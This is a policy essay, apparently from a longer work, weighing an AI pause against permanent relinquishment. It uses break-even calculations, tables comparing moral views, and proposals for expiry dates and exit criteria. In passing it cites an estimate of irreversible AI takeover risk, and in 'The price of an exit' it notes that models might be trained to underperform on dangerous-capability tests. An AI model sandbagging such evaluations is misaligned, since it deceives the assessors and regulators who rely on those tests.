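### A vast future may contain vast suffering

The impersonal argument against relinquishment assumes that a huge future would be good. People with suffering-focused views doubt this because they think preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. Some of them count only suffering, while others would accept a little of it in exchange for enough happiness.

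Even a moderate version of the suffering argument can reverse the impersonal argument. Suppose one life in every 100 in a galaxy-wide civilisation would be so terrible that it outweighed the other 99, even if they were all good. Settling the galaxy would then do more harm than good, and the astronomical number of future lives that makes relinquishment look like a catastrophe would become a reason in its favour. Unlike the consent argument, this argument still depends on comparing expected gains and losses, but it weighs them differently.

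The essayist Brian Tomasik has described several ways a spacefaring civilisation could multiply suffering. It might spread wild animals, many of which starve or are eaten soon after birth, to other planets. It might run detailed simulations of creatures that can feel pain, or use programs that suffer while doing their work. Advanced AI makes all of this easier. A regime could also make cruelty last by using AI to lock in its rules.

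A future without advanced AI would also contain a great deal of suffering. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most from factory farms. Wild animals would go on starving. Bostrom counts widespread human and animal suffering among the downsides of forgoing superintelligence. A well-designed system might end factory farming by making meat without animals, and may be the only way to ever help wild animals on a large scale. Humanity might also settle other planets without advanced AI, in which case relinquishment would only postpone the harm of doing so.

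The best reply to this is that a humanity without simulated minds could never be nearly as numerous as one with them, so far fewer lives could go badly. But a ban on human-level AI would not stop anyone from running huge numbers of simpler programs, some of which might suffer as animals do. Relinquishment could also leave animals in factory farms if it prevented a kinder technology from being developed. Whether relinquishment would reduce suffering therefore depends mainly on who would control advanced AI and what they would want, and suffering-focused writers disagree about that.

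The strictest view, that only suffering counts, isn't really an argument for relinquishment. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it would oblige a ruler to kill everyone if the ruler had a weapon that could do it instantly and painlessly. Applied to AI, the view would rank a quick extinction caused by machines that feel nothing above an AI-free world in which people and animals go on suffering. Most people with suffering-focused views reject this conclusion because they also value other things, such as people's wish to go on living.

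The moderate views support a conditional prohibition that adds a third condition to the two in the Statement on Superintelligence, which are safety and public support. A government could meet those two and then use a fully obedient superintelligence to run factory farms on several planets. Someone worried about suffering would also want evidence that the people in control would prevent this. Permanent relinquishment makes sense only to someone who thinks such evidence will never come, and who expects humanity without advanced AI to stay small or to become much kinder.

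## How the chance of permanence should affect the decision to pause

A government might want advanced AI eventually and still refuse to pause because it fears the pause would never end. How much weight it should give that fear depends on how likely a permanent pause is, how bad it would be, and how much safer pausing would make AI.

### The break-even chance of permanence

Suppose that building advanced AI now carries a 20% catastrophe risk and that a pause would cut it to 10%. As before, success is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future without advanced AI is worth *v*. Building now is then worth 0.8, a pause that ends is worth 0.9, and a pause that never ends is worth *v*. If *q* is the chance that the pause never ends, pausing is worth

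0.9 × (1 − *q*) + *v* × *q*

This is more than 0.8 whenever

*q* < 0.1/(0.9 − *v*)

With *v* at 0, a pause gains 0.1 compared with building now if it ends and loses 0.8 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11%. With *v* at 0.5, the break-even chance is 25%. If *v* is above 0.8, even a permanent ban is better than building now, so the chance of permanence is no reason to reject a pause.

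More generally, if the risk is *x0* now and *x1* after the pause, the break-even chance is (*x0* − *x1*)/(1 − *x1* − *v*).

| Risk if built now | Risk after the pause | Break-even chance if *v* = 0 | Break-even chance if *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 20% | 2% | 18% | 38% |
| 75% | 40% | 58% | Any chance |

The last row uses an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which American regulation cuts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Someone who believes those figures can accept a pause that is more likely than not to become permanent. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should reject a pause with even a 1% chance of becoming permanent, unless *v* is at least 0.5.

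In the earlier illustration, a worldwide ban, once adopted, had an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 37% chance of lasting a century. On the impersonal view, a delay of centuries matters little, so the figure to compare with 11% is 8%, and the pause is narrowly worthwhile. For people now alive, the relevant figure is 37%, and the pause is not worthwhile. But both figures are for a ban with no planned end, and a two-year suspension should be much less likely to last that long. The 10–50% estimate in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* includes much shorter delays, so it is too high for either comparison.

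Only the chance of permanence that a pause adds should count. If a government expects racing ahead to lead to a frightening accident and then a harsh ban lasting generations, it should subtract the chance of that from *q*.

### Counting the people who die during the pause

Under Bostrom's person-affecting figures, people live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *v* is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. The break-even chance is then 11.5%, almost the same as for someone who takes the impersonal view and thinks a future without advanced AI is worthless. If success added only 20 years of life, *v* would be 40/60 and the break-even chance would be 43%.

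These thresholds leave out everyone who dies during the pause. Building now gives people an average of 1,120 more years. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a two-year pause gives them about 1,200, and the break-even chance of permanence falls to 6.9%. If the pause lasts longer than about five years, the deaths cancel the gain in safety, and pausing isn't worthwhile even if the pause is certain to end. At the 0.75% that Carlsmith uses, which is closer to today's death rate, the limit is about 17 years, or somewhat less if we account for ageing.

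| Length of a pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% | Break-even chance if 2.5% die each year | Break-even chance if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths ignored | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 2 years | 6.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 years | Not worthwhile | 8.4% |
| 10 years | Not worthwhile | 5.1% |

Counting the deaths therefore matters little when judging a short pause but a lot when judging a long one. This is awkward for supporters of long pauses, because those are probably also the most likely to become permanent.

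### Four policies under each moral view

The next table compares four policies using invented inputs. With no pause, the risk is 20%. A short late pause starts once developers have a finished system, lasts two years, cuts the risk to 10% and has a 1% chance of becoming permanent. A conditional prohibition lasts 20 years, cuts the risk to 2% and has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The fourth policy is a permanent ban. The first row gives average remaining years of life, assuming Carlsmith's death rate. The next two rows give each policy's value as a share of the value of success.

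| View | No pause | Short late pause | Conditional prohibition | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 1,120 years | 1,231 years | 1,084 years | 40 years |
| Impersonal, *v* near 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Impersonal, *v* = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Consent | Wrong | Wrong unless the public accepts a 10% risk | Best | Binds later generations without asking them |
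| McKibben's view that people have enough | Worst | Hardly better | Good while it lasts | Best |
| Suffering-focused, moderate | Depends on who controls the AI | Depends on who controls the AI | Best, with an added test on suffering | Best only if nobody could ever pass that test |

The short late pause does better than no pause in all three rows with numbers, which is why so many people who disagree about AI can support one. The conditional prohibition is harder to judge. On the person-affecting view, it would do better than no pause if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 7%, rather than 10%. On the impersonal view with *v* near 0, it would do better than the short pause if that chance were below about 9%. So people who agree about ethics and the danger of AI could still choose different policies because they disagree about the political question of how likely the prohibition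 is to become permanent.

The impersonal rows leave out the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Carlsmith assumes this risk is 0.1% a year, which would lower the value of the 20-year prohibition by about 0.02.

### What a pause keeps open

A government that pauses can still build advanced AI later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open option value. People often give it as their first reason for pausing, but it is smaller than it seems unless the government might later decide to build the AI.

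Suppose ten years of research would reveal whether the catastrophe risk is 2% or 38%, and that the two are equally likely. If *v*, the value of a future without advanced AI, is 0.7, the government should build in the first case and refuse in the second, so waiting is worth half of 0.98 plus half of 0.7, or 0.84. Building now is worth 0.8. But if *v* is 0.3, the government should build in both cases, because building is worth 0.62 even at a 38% risk. The research then doesn't change the decision, and waiting is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer. Learning about the risk is therefore most useful to people who think a future without advanced AI would be quite good.

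In Bostrom's model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and to wait if it keeps failing them. He adds that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change what they do.

The option to build advanced AI can also disappear. A ban meant to be permanent can be reversed only while there are people who know how to build the technology, a government with the power to change the law, and citizens who are free to argue for the change. If a ban destroyed the chip industry and made it a crime to propose rebuilding it, it could still be legally repealable centuries later, but reversing it in practice might be impossible. An 80-year-old would probably die within a decade or so, and would then lose the option even if the law could still be changed.

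A government that declines to pause now may also be unable to pause later. *The Closing Window* (2026) analyses how events and changes in AI development could make restraint harder even for governments that want it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for stopping early. AI chips will spread, and governments may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous system exists, inspectors will have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive. Governments therefore have to weigh the risk that an early pause never ends against the risk that waiting makes a pause impossible.

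### Who imposes the pause

Bostrom compares three arrangements, and the ones that buy more time are also more likely to become permanent.

The leading company could pause on its own by taking extra precautions until a rival catches up, which needs no regulator or inspectors. The rival might agree to stop too if the evidence of danger were strong, but each new company that reaches the same level makes this harder. Because current leads are only a few months, pausing alone might cut the risk only from 20% to 19%. That would still be worthwhile if the chance of the pause becoming permanent were below about 1%, and the real chance is probably far smaller.

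A government moratorium can last longer because, at least within the country, one company can't end it by catching up. It also gives officials more power. Bostrom worries about bureaucracy, about AI moving into military programmes, and about leaders using it to seize control of their own state. He thinks rules allowing development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but that sensible criteria would be difficult to write precisely enough.

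An international ban on all new frontier systems that inspectors could verify would avoid some of these problems, since no army would be exempt. But it would also be the most likely to become permanent, because competition could no longer end it. If governments enforced it loosely to reduce that risk, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause can go wrong besides becoming permanent. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It might produce paperwork that slows useful products without addressing the real dangers. Countries might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in a conflict. Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if it failed. If no disaster followed, the public may ignore the next warning. The campaign might also radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies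 to unite against safety researchers. A successful pause might cause a recession and a gloomier politics in which people fight over a fixed amount of wealth, or prolong the dangers that better AI would have reduced.

Critics answer that most of the entries on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause, which is no argument against a good one. They have a point, but a government can't be sure of getting a good one. It can compare how bad each failure would be. Suppose the pause might backfire and raise the risk to 30%, perhaps because careless developers carried on in secret. With *v* at 0, backfiring is 0.2 worse than a pause that works, while permanence is 0.9 worse, four and a half times as much. If the chance of permanence is 5%, the pause is still worthwhile unless its chance of backfiring is above about 27%. Most of the failures on Bostrom's list are survivable, and a government should worry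 about them mainly in proportion to their likelihood.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's essay defends slowing down, though he also thinks never building superintelligence would be "a serious mistake". He argues that safety work takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity dies unless developers take that time. He thinks that people who accept this and still oppose all significant restraint are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He wants governments to be able to stop if the evidence gets worse, which he calls "building the brakes", and they can develop that ability without stopping now.

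His numbers make the case for a few years of delay look strong, if the world could coordinate perfectly. Each year of waiting exposes the average person to a 0.75% chance of dying and civilisation to a 0.1% chance of some other existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks each year of delay would easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. People could still disagree on moral grounds about a year that cut the risk by half a point, because it would be worthwhile for civilisation but not for most people now alive.

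On whether governments would make the effort, he borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows what governments can do, but the Allies were fighting an enemy who was already attacking them.

Carlsmith expects compute controls to hold for at least a few years but doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades, because algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half, though progress might slow during a pause or AI might speed it up.

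Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step once it is safe enough. A national regulator can do both. It can examine a company's safety case, much as aviation regulators examine an aircraft design, without passing the company's secrets to its rivals. An international body would find approval much harder, because the United States would expect any Chinese inspectors who saw its algorithms to report them to Beijing, and China would expect the same of American inspectors. Rival governments could therefore agree to stop more easily than they could agree to start again, even if both wanted to.

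He also worries about harms that would arise even if a pause worked. International enforcement tends to concentrate power, especially if it merges AI development into one project or relies on one country's military dominance. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments. Badly timed restrictions might provoke a backlash. He still supports a serious effort at restraint, but rejects the idea that people worried about AI should work on nothing else. Trying to learn how to make AI safe is worthwhile with or without a pause.

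### Writing a pause that can end

People who want a pause but fear permanence usually recommend four things: an expiry date, written exit criteria, scheduled reviews and continued safety research.

Carlsmith suggests expiry dates as a way to keep enforcement bodies from entrenching themselves, but an expiry date limits permanence much better if the law or treaty also limits renewals. Swiss moratoriums on genetically modified crops have always had end dates, and Parliament has always extended them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and it expired in February 2026.

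A date far in the future can also give everyone a time to prepare for, which an open-ended pause does not. *AI 2040* sets such a date. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its planners think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Exit criteria matter more than dates if the aim is safety, but they can easily be too demanding. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

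- a field of alignment research with years of success behind it;
- a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology; and
- a single, globally monitored development project.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met within 30 years, there would be a 41% chance of meeting the original four and a 21% chance of meeting all seven. Each condition is reasonable, but together they could keep a ban in place for a very long time. Carlsmith similarly thinks that standards such as formal proof or near-unanimous consensus are a mistake, because they leave out the downsides of waiting another year.

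A looser test avoids this problem by accepting more risk. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which developers delay a system with a given dangerous ability until stated safeguards are in place. AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors eventually estimate each company's risk, and that a company could continue if it stayed below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. The group admits that this limit is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A company that stayed at the 1% limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But a company could conceivably meet this test, whereas nobody knows how to meet a demand for proof.

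The chance that a scheduled review ends a pause depends on what happens if the reviewers disagree. Suppose the United States and China review a pause every five years, and each independently has a 50% chance of wanting to end it. The pause has a 25% chance of ending at a given review if both must vote to lift it, and a 75% chance if both must vote to renew it. Scher and colleagues would have the two countries lead a small council, because an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve each change. Freitas-Groff thinks old policies survive mainly because people neglect them, so reviews may also help by drawing attention back to the pause.

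Allowing continued safety research is the hardest feature to write into law, because the same work often makes AI more capable. AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results, so a company that used this compute to build a better model would also help its competitors. It treats a full pause as a stopgap until rules like this are ready. Regulators could then loosen the limits a few percentage points at a time, which is politically easier than ending a pause all at once.

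### The price of an exit

People who want to break or outlast the pause can exploit every one of these features. Companies that know the expiry date can stockpile chips and data, then race as soon as the pause ends. A government that dislikes the pause can refuse to renew it. Companies will press assessors for low estimates, and they might train their models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, though AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this.

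Scher and colleagues think research is the most dangerous of these openings. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. Their treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 leading AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025). After two years of progress at that rate, two chips could do what 16 did. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, including research on better chips, although they say they dislike doing so. It allows research on specific uses such as diagnosing disease.

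Carlsmith draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects any pause to weaken after a few years, so he thinks the time should go to safety research on real systems, including research done by AI. If governments use a pause only to prevent progress, they will be no safer when it collapses than when it began. The disagreement is over how long a strict ban would last, since forbidding a great deal of research makes sense if people expect the ban to last 50 years but not if they expect five.

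The same formula can be used to weigh a pause's strength against its chance of becoming permanent. Suppose a strict ban with no exit would cut the risk from 20% to 5% but has a 15% chance of becoming permanent, while a pause with all four features would cut the risk to 10% and has a 3% chance of becoming permanent. With *v* at 0, the strict ban is worth 0.81 and the weaker pause 0.87. The strict ban is better only for people who put *v* above about 0.55. People who expect a future without advanced AI to be bad should therefore be willing to accept a weaker pause in return for a reliable way out.

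### When the moral views disagree

A government can't set its policy by working out which moral view is right, because philosophers haven't managed to and its citizens disagree. It could act on the view it finds most convincing, but if it has 40% confidence in that view and splits the rest among three others, it will be acting on a view it thinks is probably wrong.

The government could instead weight each view by its confidence in that view, as people do with uncertain facts. But the views use different units, and there is no obvious way to convert between a year of life for someone alive today and a share of everything humanity might ever achieve. If the government simply counts lives, the impersonal view will outweigh the others even at 1% confidence, because trillions of future people are at stake. Many philosophers regard this as another form of fanaticism.

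One way around the problem is to put each view on the same scale, scoring its best policy 1 and its worst 0. On the person-affecting row of the table, the short pause then scores 1 and the conditional prohibition about 0.88. On the consent view, if the public hasn't accepted the risk, the short pause scores 0 and the prohibition 1. A government that divided its confidence between those two views would need only about 11% confidence in the consent view to prefer the prohibition. But this result depends heavily on the scale, which makes the gap between the two policies about eight times as large on the consent view as on the person-affecting view, and nobody has a good argument that this ratio is right.

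Bostrom's moral parliament avoids the arithmetic by giving each view delegates in proportion to the government's confidence in it and having them bargain over what they care about most. Delegates for people now alive care mainly about speed, so they might accept a public vote before launch if the pause had a firm time limit. Delegates for later generations hardly mind a delay of decades, but they would insist on a way to end it. Delegates who put consent first could accept an expiry date if the law still required low risk and public approval. Suffering-focused delegates would ask for limits on what whoever controls the technology may do with it.

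McKibben's delegates would find it hardest to agree, since they want the ban to last. But they lose little by supporting a temporary one, because it gives them time to persuade everybody else, and later governments can renew it if they succeed. If they fail, they lose something they value either way. A permanent ban now would bind all the other delegates to a view that most of them reject, and building now would end McKibben's side's chance to win the argument. A pause that later generations can end or extend is the only arrangement that lets all of them keep arguing for what they want, provided that both choices stay open in practice.
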